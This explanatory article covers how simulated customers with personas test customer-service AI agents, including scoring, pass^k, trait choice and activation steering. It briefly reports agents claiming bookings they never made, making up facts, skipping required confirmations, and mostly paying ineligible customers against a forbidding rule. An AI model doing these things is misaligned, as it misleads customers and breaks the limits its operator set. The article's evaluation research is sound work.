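# Simulated customers with personas: how anger, impatience and vagueness change the measured performance of AI agents

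## How a simulated customer is used to test an agent

Many companies now use AI agents to handle customer requests, such as a refund or a changed booking. These agents are language models that talk to the customer and use software to act on the company's records. To test an agent before real customers use it, developers often have it talk to a second language model that is instructed to play the customer, called the simulated customer or simulator. Its instructions cover what the customer wants and can also include a persona, which describes how the customer behaves, such as whether they are calm or angry, patient or impatient, precise or vague. An agent that copes well with a calm, precise customer may do worse with an angry or vague one, and persona tests try to measure the difference.

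Most of these tests follow the pattern of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring.

### One conversation from start to finish

One retail task in τ-bench concerns a customer called Mei Davis, whose order included a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. The simulator receives an instruction that the agent never sees. Davis wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions, and should bring up both requests together. If only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction ends by describing Davis as in debt and sad today, "but very brief".

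The agent starts from a different document, the policy, which holds the company's rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, prints the retail policy in full. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes, and it must refuse requests that break the rules. Davis cannot have everything because the policy allows either one return or one exchange on a delivered order, but not both. The agent has to notice this, work out the two sums and offer Davis the choice.

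The agent can access the company's database only through tools, which are small programs for jobs such as finding a customer, fetching an order or returning items. Some tools only read the database, while others change it. A tool call is a structured request to one of these programs. The simulator is a language model (gpt-4-0613 in the original benchmark) that generates the customer's next message from its instruction and the conversation so far. It doesn't receive the agent's tool calls or their results.

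In a good run, Davis makes both requests. The agent checks Davis's identity, looks up the order and the prices of cheaper beds and chairs, and explains that only one request can go ahead. It says the return would give back $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64. Davis chooses the return and confirms, and the agent makes the tool call that records it. When Davis has nothing more to ask, the simulator produces a fixed stop marker, which ends the conversation and starts the automatic check.

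A short program compares the final database with the one a correct return would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct return scores zero if either figure is missing. The agent's other wording and the lookups it makes don't affect the score.

Scoring the database can catch an agent that claims to have done something it hasn't, which scoring the chat could miss. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that announces "Your flight has been booked" and is scored on whether a reservation exists in the database. But this method can pass bad runs and fail good ones. Yao and colleagues, in the version published in 2025, point out that an agent could issue Davis's return without asking for confirmation, in breach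 of the policy, and still pass. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in the policy and came up with a better solution for the customer.

Some later benchmarks check a little more than the end result. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a test built from Chinese home-goods support conversations, also verifies that the agent used the required lookup tools. This helps to catch hallucinated replies, in which the agent makes up a fact it should have looked up.

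### What the tasks contain

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and the tasks involve cancelling or modifying pending orders, returning or exchanging delivered ones, changing addresses and answering questions. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations.

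The airline rules are more complicated, because baggage allowances and changes depend on cabin class and membership tier. In one task, a customer with a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles wants to fly to San Francisco instead. The airline does not allow changes to such tickets but does allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook.

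Yao and colleagues put much of their effort into making sure that each instruction had exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulator might pick a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistake. The researchers drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, and rewrote the instruction until they saw no remaining ambiguity. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo as the agent and manually checked every task with a low or zero success rate.

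The format has spread. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an agent that has tools and policies, and runs without a person. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a Microsoft project with 507 tasks in retail, hospitality, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk.

Scores have risen too. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, with gpt-4-0613 simulating the customer. Text agents that reason before they answer reach about 85%, according to Sierra's 2026 *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, which also included corrections to the old tasks. The new banking tasks in that release were much harder. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, solved about a quarter of them.

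### Success rate and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent meets the task's success conditions. As an average it hides something: an agent at 67% might solve the same two-thirds of its tasks every time, or it might solve every task two times in three. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") to tell these apart. It is the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate runs, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs each task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate is

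pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For each task, the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

If an agent solves a task in 2 of 3 runs, the fraction for k = 1 is C(2,1)/C(3,1) = 2/3, which is the plain success rate. The three runs make three possible pairs, and only one pair contains both successes, so pass^2 = 1/3. The only group of three includes the failure, so pass^3 = 0. If the agent solves a second task in all 3 runs, that task scores 1 for every k, and the averages over both tasks are 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 for k = 1, 2 and 3.

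Pass@k, an older measure with a similar name, is the chance of at least one success in k runs. It suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Scores on the two measures can differ greatly. When Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times in 2026, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% of them every time.

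The second number matters to a business because a customer can't have twenty conversations and choose the best one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that refuses one customer a refund and grants it to another in the same circumstances, which exposes the airline to reputational damage and possibly to legal liability. The business also has to pay for supervision, because an automation that succeeds four times in five "still has to be supervised" (*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, 2026).

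How fast pass^k falls as k grows depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per run has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 cubed). That calculation assumes every task is equally hard for the agent, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs on Thinkingbox. If that had been its chance on each task, it would have solved about 0.03% of the tasks in all twenty runs, but it solved 47.53% (241 of 507). The model is therefore dependable on a large share of the tasks and either erratic or unsuccessful on the rest.

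Pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, is particularly useful in persona tests. With an angry customer, an agent might usually solve a task that it would otherwise always solve. Its success rate would fall only slightly, but pass^k at a high k would fall much more.

### Why the customer is a model, and why it is so cooperative

People could play Mei Davis, and in some studies they have, but this is slow. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to play the customer in τ-bench and expected each person to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. When Barres and colleagues used gpt-4.1 as both customer and agent in 2025, they paid about 15 cents per task, and about $40 to run all three of their domains once. Repetition is also a problem with people, because pass^k requires many runs of the same task and a person who has already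 done it knows what is coming.

Recorded conversations are cheap and perfectly repeatable, but the customer's lines can't change in response to the agent. If the agent asks for a zip code where the recorded clerk asked for an order number, the customer's next line no longer fits. To address this, earlier dialogue researchers built simulated customers that followed hand-written rules or a symbolic description of the goal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, trace the move from rule-based and statistical simulators to language models.

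Because a language model can reply to anything, it can also invent an order number or drift from its task. To guard against this, Barres and colleagues prompt their simulator to follow its scenario strictly, make nothing up, and treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown. They also tell it to reveal facts gradually, as the agent asks for them, and to end the conversation once its goal is met.

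The need for a single correct outcome also favours a cooperative customer, since one who would not name a payment method might leave the agent with no way to finish. Li and colleagues say their simulator "represents a cooperative user with a fixed objective". It holds back further details at the start but gives them when the agent asks. The standard customer in these benchmarks therefore answers the agent's questions and stays to the end. Some of this cooperation is designed, and some seems to come from the models playing the customer, which Zhou and colleagues found "excessively cooperative" compared with people.

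### What a customer wants and how it behaves

Nearly all of the Davis instruction describes what the customer wants. The last sentence, which covers the debt, the sadness and the brevity, describes how the customer behaves, and deleting it would not change the expected return or the two expected figures. Yao and colleagues wanted agents to be consistent "across different kinds of users with the same request", but their tasks do not test this directly, because each task has a single instruction that specifies one manner.

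τ²-bench went some way towards separating the two. It splits the instruction into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer does not know, and how to respond as the conversation unfolds. For its new telecom tasks it adds a persona on top. The "Hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is uneasy with technology, gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and shares information only when asked.

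That persona resembles a real person, but it is poorly suited to measuring how anxiety affects an agent, because it combines anxiety with limited knowledge and reticence. Barres and colleagues also assigned personas to tasks at random, so the Hard customers had different problems from the Easy ones. To isolate a trait (one controlled feature of a persona, such as anger), a tester needs a baseline customer, which is the same simulated customer on the same task without the trait.

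In the τ-bench loop, a tester can swap the customer while keeping the agent and the scoring fixed, so any lasting change in the score comes from the swap. The agent is not necessarily to blame for that change. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither model had been asked to play a customer with a different temper. Simulators also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators read retail conversations with gpt-4.1 as the customer, and in 12% of them a simulator error had made the task impossible to complete.

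Difficult customers make scores harder to interpret. If an impatient customer leaves before giving the order number, no agent could have completed the task. But the agent is at fault if an angry customer demands an answer at once and it makes one up without looking at the order. The automatic check gives both runs a zero, so when only the customer's manner changes, the change in score doesn't show how much the agent was responsible for.

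## Choosing the customer traits to vary

How much a fall in score reveals about the agent depends on the trait that caused it. An angry customer may differ only in wording, while a vague one can withhold a necessary fact for several turns. Researchers have chosen which traits to vary in at least five ways, and sometimes use the same word, such as "impatient", for quite different behaviour.

### Where the lists come from

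A company's own service conversations are the most direct source of customer traits. For ECom-Bench, Wang and colleagues gave language models real conversations and had them describe the customers under fixed headings: consumer type, emotion, attention to detail, patience, trust, awareness of their rights, and way of asking questions and communicating. This produced hundreds of personas, including a "value-oriented" shopper who is calm, waits patiently, trusts the staff and asks short, direct questions.

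Basing these personas on people who contacted a real shop is a good reason to use them. But the models could only fill in headings that the researchers had already chosen, and Wang and colleagues say that this choice rests mainly on domain expertise, without enough theoretical validation or empirical analysis. Although the conversations could show that a customer was patient, they didn't establish that patience was worth recording.

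*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes RealUserSim, a method that uses a model to extract demographic details, behavioural instructions and sample messages from a person's chats. The chats come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so these people were writing to a general chatbot, not to a company about a problem such as a late parcel.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, started from marketing research on difficult customers and from studies of how people talk to chatbots. They dropped behaviour that a text conversation can't contain, such as hitting staff, and left out toxic content for ethical reasons. That left eight types of customer, which they merged in pairs into four behaviours:

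- asking for something the agent has no tool for, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool has no seat option
- digressing into personal interests, and complaining if the agent ignores them
- becoming impatient, with insults, threats or demands to hurry
- sending incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2" or "I want to res"

One advantage of these behaviours is that other researchers had already observed them in people. Merging them loses some detail, though, because customers with illegitimate complaints share a category with customers who don't know what the agent can do, and a company might want its agent to treat the two groups differently.

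*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from PayPal, describes each customer by a more general set of traits, the Big Five from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which here means anxiety and emotional volatility. Each trait gets a score from 0 to 1, and testers can add others, such as patience. To create a large population, the software draws each score from a normal distribution and cuts off anything outside that range. A tester who wants several hundred disagreeable customers can set the average agreeableness to 0.2.

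The framework also compares personas by weighted cosine similarity, which Agarwal and colleagues use to measure how diverse a population is. Cosine similarity only compares the proportions between scores, so a customer with 0.1 on every trait and one with 0.9 on every trait would get a similarity of 1, which Agarwal and colleagues treat as meaning that two personas are identical.

Results that Agarwal and colleagues published in August 2026 show how easily a persona effect can appear in a small test. With gpt-5.2 as a customer-support agent and gpt-5-mini as the customer, a language-model judge marked 2 of 19 conversations as failures, one with an "Impatient" persona and one with an "Aggressive" persona. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that personality predicts failure in the judge's assessment. They also ran every combination of task and persona 16 more times, with gpt-5.2 in both roles,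 and checked whether the agent reached the goal. It did so in all 16 runs of the task and Impatient persona that the judge had marked as a failure. In 80 runs with each persona, the agent failed 5 times with the Aggressive persona and 3 times with the "Analytical" one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, October 2026) varies customers' emotions instead of their personalities. It uses 22 emotions in five families (anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment) from the psychologist Paul Ekman's Atlas of Emotions. It combines each emotion with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, giving 22 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 594 conditions. Varying these traits separately allows a frustrated customer to be warm and trusting or cold and suspicious, a difference that a label such as "angry" does not capture.

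Each task gets the condition that seems to suit it. A language model reads the request and describes how the customer probably feels, software finds the closest of the 594 conditions, and the simulator receives an instruction written for that condition. Because the emotion depends on the task, if agents do worse with anxious customers, the tasks that make customers anxious may simply be harder. With only 580 tasks for 594 conditions, the benchmark also can't measure each condition separately. It does include a version of every task without the emotion, which allows a fair test of emotional instructions as a whole.

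The last kind of list is based on what goes wrong in conversations, not on personality. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, November 2026) uses a cooperative baseline customer and 13 kinds of friction. Some of its customers reveal a detail only when asked, switch to a different request or demand to speak to a person. Others make typing errors, or give a wrong booking number or date and correct it in their next message.

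Other models built the agents in this benchmark in different ways, but the agents and the simulated customer all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents resolved 66% of tickets with the baseline customer and fewer with each of the other 13 customers. With the self-correcting customer, the rate was less than half the baseline, because agents often issued a payment or changed the ticket before the correction arrived. A tester working from a list of emotions or personality traits would probably not have thought to include self-correction. The size of each gap is less certain, because each ticket had only one assigned behaviour and some behaviours may have been assigned to harder tickets.

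### Three ways to write the same trait

Once testers have chosen a trait, they have to describe it to the simulator. Suppose a baseline customer writes, "Please change the delivery address on order 4417 to 12 Mill Lane," and the tester wants the same request from an anxious customer.

The simplest way to specify a trait is with a label. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026), a study from the communications company Dialpad, describes an anxious customer in one example as "Hesitant", "Repetitive", "Apologetic" and in need of reassurance, with a few sample phrases. The simulator has to infer how such a person would ask for a change of address, and different models may produce different behavior.

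A tester can also define a persona by scoring its traits numerically. In the framework of Agarwal and colleagues, the "Anxious" persona has a neuroticism of 0.9 and an extraversion of 0.2. The software matches each score to one of five levels and adds a description of that level to the simulator's instructions. For example, an agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging". Numbers make it easy to order personas and generate many of them, but the simulator still receives a set of adjectives.

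Konnelly and colleagues propose describing the customer's language. They set eight features to none, low, medium or high: questions, message length, hedging (words such as "maybe"), politeness, filler words, capital letters, internet acronyms and positive or negative feeling. They also give the customer some background and rules about what it must and must not do. Their anxious customer hedges a lot, asks many questions, is very polite and writes messages of medium length. The request might become, "Sorry to bother you, I think I maybe put the wrong address on order 4417? Could you change it to 12 Mill Lane, if that's okay?" A tester can count the two questions and the two hedges and check that the order number and address are still there.

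In a study published in October 2026, Konnelly and colleagues compared labels with rates by writing eight personas both ways and running them against five customer-service agents. They used a rank correlation to measure how closely the observed rates followed the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With gpt-5-mini as the customer, the correlation rose from 0.15 with labels to 0.57 with rates, and with Claude Opus 5 it rose from 0.24 to 0.63. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.02 both times, so using rates doesn't work with every model.

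The added rules explain part of the improvement. In a separate test with gpt-5-mini, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 for labels. A persona can follow its rates and still sound artificial. Some simulated customers kept repeating "Thank you so much!", and others began sentence after sentence with "um".

The anxious persona also has the same weakness as the flustered librarian in τ²-bench, because it mixes anxiety with reticence. The simulated customer is instructed both to use nervous wording and to withhold full details until reassured, so either could cause a fall in score.

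### Changes of tone, information and task

The main risk in choosing traits is misreading a fall in score, because its meaning depends on what the trait changes. Some traits change only the customer's tone, others change what the agent learns and when, and a few change what the agent has to do.

| Trait | What it changes | What a fall in score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Tone, provided the customer still answers questions | The agent handled the same facts worse because of the way the customer spoke |
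| Low patience | Information, if the customer leaves early | The agent was too slow, or no agent could have finished in time |
| Vagueness | Information, which arrives late or unclear | The agent guessed when it should have asked, or the customer never gave the answer |
| Digression | Information, because irrelevant remarks surround the request | The agent lost track of the request or spent too many turns on the remarks |
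| Impossible requests | The task, because the agent now has something to refuse | The agent struggled with a harder task, whatever the customer's manner |

A drop in performance is the clearest evidence against an agent when only the customer's tone has changed. The "frustrated" customer of Devanathan and colleagues differs from an ordinary one in little except tone, since it expresses annoyance but still answers direct factual questions. Another of their customers sounds alarmed about a minor problem or calm about a serious one. The company's rules base a ticket's priority on objective criteria, but agents let the customer's tone influence it. Devanathan and colleagues attribute the whole drop across their 13 behaviours to agents gathering too little information. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because an agent can know all the facts and still choose the wrong priority.

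Anger can shorten a conversation as well as change its tone. Singh and colleagues let a dissatisfied customer end the conversation, and the run counts as a failure if the task is not complete. A customer who leaves early also gives the agent less time to learn what it needs. The researchers chose this rule to penalise agents that ask unnecessary questions, but as a result their scores combine the effect of emotional language with the effect of a shorter conversation.

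Impatience is even harder to compare across studies. The impatient customers of Shim and colleagues insult, threaten or hurry the agent after a failure or delay, but the simulator is built to make them supply everything the task requires, so the trait mostly changes their tone. In ECom-Bench, low patience can make customers leave before they give the agent what it needs, so the trait changes how much information the agent gets. The Impatient persona of Agarwal and colleagues has high extraversion and high neuroticism, but its definition includes no patience score. An agent could do well with one of these customers and badly with another, and both results would be labeled as performance with impatient customers.

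A tester who varies vagueness needs to know whether asking the customer a question would have helped. Devanathan and colleagues wrote many of their tickets in pairs that open with the same message but require different outcomes, so an agent that guesses instead of asking will get at least one of the pair wrong. The customer also has to answer when asked, and the conversation has to be long enough for the agent to use the answer. Their conversations allow at most five customer messages, and the customer who switches requests may not mention the real problem until the third. With a limit like this, the conversation can end before the agent gets the information it needs.

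A customer who digresses still gives the agent the necessary facts but mixes them with unrelated remarks. In Shim and colleagues' simulation, a customer booking a train might ask where to go first on the trip, and complain if the agent doesn't respond. The agent gets no credit in the database check for a friendly answer, so a lower score reflects how the interruptions affected the booking. An agent that ignores every remark could still pass.

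Impossible requests are different because they add work for the agent. Shim and colleagues give the customer three extra requests that the agent cannot fulfil, such as one for nutritional information about a restaurant's menu. The correct final database stays the same, but the agent must decline these requests and carry on with the rest of the task. Comparing this customer with the usual baseline shows how well the agent handles the extra requests. To find out whether anger makes the agent handle them worse, a tester would have to compare an angry customer with a calm one who makes the same impossible requests.

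Even a calm customer can be a hard test for an agent. In some of the airline support tickets in Context2Agent Bench, customers who weren't eligible for a payment asked for an exception in ordinary, polite language. Devanathan and colleagues found that roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the rule that forbade it.

### How common these customers are

Besides listing the traits its customers might show, a company needs to know how common each one is. Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of calm customers and 70% of angry ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of 80%, but if only one customer in twenty is angry, the company should expect 89%. The 20-point gap is useful in both cases, but the average is a good estimate of real performance only if it is weighted by the real proportions.

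Surveys make anger look common because they count people rather than conversations. In the 2025 National Customer Rage Survey of Americans, 77% of customers had had a problem with a product or service in the past year. Of those, 64% felt rage and half raised their voice, according to *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025). AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows* reports from the same survey that only 15% of Americans admitted to acting uncivilly toward a business in the past year. In the 2023 edition, the question about shouting concerned each person's most serious problem, according to WUNC's *Press 1 for more anger* (2023). Someone who contacted ten companies and shouted at one would therefore count as a person who shouted.

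*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) analyses 10,858 individual messages from people playing customers and finds that a high proportion are emotionally neutral. It notes a similar result in *EmoTwiCS* (2023), a collection of real Dutch customer-service conversations on Twitter, and attributes both results to people contacting a company to get something done.

The emotions in τ-Emotion-Bench don't closely match those of real customers. None of its 22 emotions is neutral, and a language model simulates them. Among the 1,958 successful conversations that Singh and colleagues selected for training, the customer was excited in 35% and peaceful in 25%. Selecting for success and balancing the domains may have shifted these shares, but the mix is still far from both the angry callers in the surveys and the neutral messages in the service conversations.

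A company could use automatic sentiment labels to count angry customers in its own records, but the count may be inaccurate. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) compares customers' tone with their predicted satisfaction across 70,000 support conversations. In nearly 6,000 of them, the tone was negative but predicted satisfaction was high (4 or 5). The customer may have been describing an unpleasant problem that the company then solved, so a negative label doesn't reliably identify a difficult customer or a failed conversation.

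None of these figures gives the share of service conversations in which the customer is angry, impatient or vague, or how often the three occur together. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) suggests a way to check a simulated population. It summarises the task in each real chatbot conversation, has a simulator attempt the same task, labels both sets of conversations on eight dimensions, including emotion, length and feedback, and compares the two distributions. A company could use the same method with its own service records to check whether its simulated customers lose their temper more often than its real ones.

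## Making a language model hold a trait through a conversation

The model playing the customer has to show its assigned trait from the first message to the last. This is difficult because developers train chat models to be helpful, and a model told to be impatient often turns polite and cooperative after a few exchanges. The agent then faces an impatient customer for only part of the test, so the measured effect of impatience may be too small.

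Testers can make a trait last in four main ways: describe it in a prompt, give the simulated customer a numeric emotional state that changes after every message, retrain the model on conversations that show the trait, or alter the model's internal activity as it writes. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar et al., 2026) compares all of these except the numeric state.

### Describing the trait in a prompt

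For their persona prompts, He and colleagues described four traits (impatience, confusion, skepticism and incoherence) at five levels each. At level 1 of impatience, the customer stays calm and doesn't mind waiting. At level 5, the customer interrupts, complains about every step and may threaten to leave. GPT-4.1 turned the chosen description into a persona, added a paragraph about why the customer was contacting the company, and then played the customer with both texts as its instructions.

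Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, describe another PayPal system that, like AgentWorld, turns numeric trait scores into wording for the prompt. It also scores five emotional states from 0 to 1 and adjusts them to the situation. A payment dispute adds 0.25 to frustration and subtracts 0.20 from trust, so the same customer is angrier at the start of a dispute than at the start of a purchase. But the software sets these scores only once, at the start of the conversation, so the prompt describes the same frustration whether the agent solves the problem or ignores it.

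The prompt stays in the model's input throughout the conversation, so it isn't obvious why its effect should fade. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers had the model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's side, and used the difference in its internal activity to measure how far it was in the user's role. They then had it write the user's messages in 100 long conversations from the RealUserSim data. With all four kinds of prompt they tried, the measure fell as the conversation went on. The model was apparently drifting back toward its usual role as an assistant, which would make a simulated angry customer more helpful. However, the study measured the user role in general, not anger or impatience.

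### Updating the customer's emotions after every message

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, a benchmark from June 2026 for how well models handle other people's emotions, give the simulated customer scores for anger and trust, both from 0 to 100. After each reply from the agent, the following happens:

1. The simulator writes a short private reflection on what the customer most needs, whether the reply addressed it concretely, and whether it added anything new.
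2. It chooses a change in anger and a change in trust. A generic gesture is worth 1 or 2 points, a reply that really addresses or mishandles the problem 3 to 5, and one that shifts the customer's whole attitude 6 to 8. Rare extremes can reach 10.
3. It writes the customer's next message in a tone that fits the new scores, and decides whether to continue.
4. The software adds the changes to the old scores, keeps the results between 0 and 100, and puts them in the next prompt.

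Suppose a customer who wants a late refund starts with anger at 70 and trust at 20. The agent recites the deadline, which raises anger by 4 and lowers trust by 2, to 74 and 18. Because trust is now below 20, the prompt includes an instruction that the customer need not be polite to the agent. The agent then asks what went wrong and offers a credit. Anger drops by 5 and trust rises by 4, to 69 and 22, but the customer's replies stay sharp because anger is still above 60. Because each change is limited, a single apology can't end the customer's anger.

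Zhu and colleagues describe a conversation in which a customer asked for a refund 35 days after buying a product with a 14-day refund period. The small model Qwen3-8B repeated the rule in almost the same words each time, and the customer finished with an anger score of 91 and a trust score of 8. A version that the researchers had trained on the benchmark asked about the underlying problem and offered a credit, and the customer finished with an anger score of 52 and a trust score of 58.

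Restating the scores before every message might reduce fading by reminding the model how angry the customer is. The comparison by He and colleagues used a fixed prompt, so it doesn't show how much these reminders would help.

The updates also change what a test measures. If two agents start with equally angry customers, the more tactful one soon has a calmer customer. This is realistic and suits a test of whether an agent can calm people down. It is less suited to testing whether anger makes an agent use its tools badly, because the agents no longer face the same amount of anger.

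Zhu and colleagues checked their simulator by ranking 15 models twice, with Qwen3-Max as the customer and then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, excluding the two simulators' own models. The correlation with a ranking based on people's preferences was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of these two models ranked higher when it also played the customer. Qwen3-Max came third with itself as the customer and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so testers should avoid using the same model in both roles. These checks support the ranking of agents, but they don't show that a message written at an anger level of 80 reads as angrier than one written at 60.

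### Retraining the model on labelled conversations

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers hope that a trait trained into the weights will last longer than one written in the instructions.

He and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from each of two public collections, one of telecom customer service and one of people seeking information. GPT-4.1 labelled the customers' messages for intent and for the strength of each trait. Examples of strong traits were rare, so the researchers repeated some and had GPT-5 reword a few. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on about 13,000 examples. The model learned to write only the customer's messages, given a prompt that stated the trait and its level.

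This version changed all the model's weights. LoRA, a method that needs less computation, freezes those weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where the tables B and A hold far fewer numbers than W. He and colleagues trained one adapter for each trait, with about 3,000 examples each.

Fine-tuning depends on examples in which the trait lasts. In one training conversation labelled with the highest level of impatience, the customer starts out "fed up" with poor coverage but later gives a name and address without complaint. A model fine-tuned on such conversations may learn to drop the impatience partway through.

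### Adding a trait vector to the model's activations

The method that He and colleagues propose, TraitBasis, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait vector is a list of the same length that makes the model express a trait when added to them. He and colleagues obtain and use one as follows:

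1. They take four messages from a service agent and give each one two possible customer replies, one with the trait and one without. The two replies are meant to differ only in the trait.
2. They run each conversation through the model and average its activations over all the tokens, which gives one list of numbers per conversation at each layer.
3. They subtract the list for the ordinary reply from the list for the reply with the trait, and average the four differences. The result is the trait vector P for that layer.
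4. They generate ten-turn conversations with the vector added at each layer in turn. Five people pick the layer where the trait comes through most clearly.
5. While the model plays the customer, they add the vector to the activations h at that layer: h ← h + αP. The number α sets the strength of the trait.

One pair wasn't enough, and more than four brought no further improvement. Four pairs can be enough because the model already learned in its original training how impatient people write, and the pairs only help to locate that knowledge.

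Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token. The impatient reply in the first pair has two tokens, with activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). The ordinary reply averages (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 1). If the differences for the other three pairs are (2, −1), (4, 1) and (3, −1), the mean of all four is P = (3, 0). The first activation was higher in the impatient reply in every pair, while the second was higher in some pairs and lower in others, perhaps because of the topic, so its differences averaged zero.

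Suppose the model is about to write a customer message and its activations are (1, 2). With α = 0.5 they become (2.5, 2), and with α = 1 they become (4, 2), a stronger push toward impatience. To mix traits, the tester adds several vectors, each with its own strength. If the vector for skepticism is (0, 2), adding impatience at full strength and skepticism at half strength gives (1, 2) + (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (4, 3).

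This works neatly because the two vectors are at right angles. If the skepticism vector were (2, 2), half of it would also add 1 to the first number, making the customer more impatient than intended. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work in which adding vectors succeeded when they were nearly at right angles, and other work in which the vectors for the Big Five personality traits were not independent.

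Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If all four impatient replies were also rude, the vector would include rudeness. The published pairs for confusion have this problem. One "confused" customer calls the agent's request a scam, and another writes "This is ridiculous. Hello ?? Are you being serious ??" The ordinary replies to the same messages are friendly and cooperative. The resulting vector probably adds anger and distrust as well as confusion, so if an agent does worse with this customer, confusion may not be the only reason.

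### How the methods compared

He et al. used each method to simulate customers in 20 situations, with four traits at three strengths, for a total of 240 ten-turn conversations per method. At least three people judged each item. The steered and fine-tuned customers ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the prompted ones on GPT-4.1, so the comparison with prompting changes the model as well as the method.

| Test | Trait vector | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prompt |
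|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism rating | 1,624 | 1,561 | 1,285 | 1,530 |
| Stronger trait correctly identified | 97.5% | 95.0% | 68.75% | 75.0% |
| Trait fades | 22.9% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 94.3% |
| Trait grows | 52.4% | 29.4% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Trait stays level | 24.8% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Both mixed traits recognised by people | 62.5% | 51.9% | not tested | 37.9% |
| Both mixed traits recognised by a model | 21.7% | 54.4% | not tested | 70.4% |

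To judge realism, people read two conversations with the same situation, trait and trait strength, produced by different methods, and chose the one that showed the trait more realistically. The researchers converted 960 of these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Steering's 94-point lead over prompting means people would be expected to prefer the steered customer about 63% of the time. Its 63-point lead over full fine-tuning corresponds to a preference rate of about 59%.

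In the intensity test, people read two conversations and tried to pick the one in which the customer showed the trait more strongly. Steering clearly beat prompting, but it beat fine-tuning by only 2 pairs out of 80. The test compared only the highest strength with the lowest, a neutral customer. It therefore shows that people can tell a very impatient customer from an ordinary one, but not that they can tell mild impatience from severe.

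The methods differed most in how long the trait lasted. People compared the customer's first four messages with the last four and judged whether the trait had faded, grown or stayed the same. It faded in almost all of the prompted conversations and in about two-thirds of the fine-tuned ones, but in fewer than a quarter of the steered ones.

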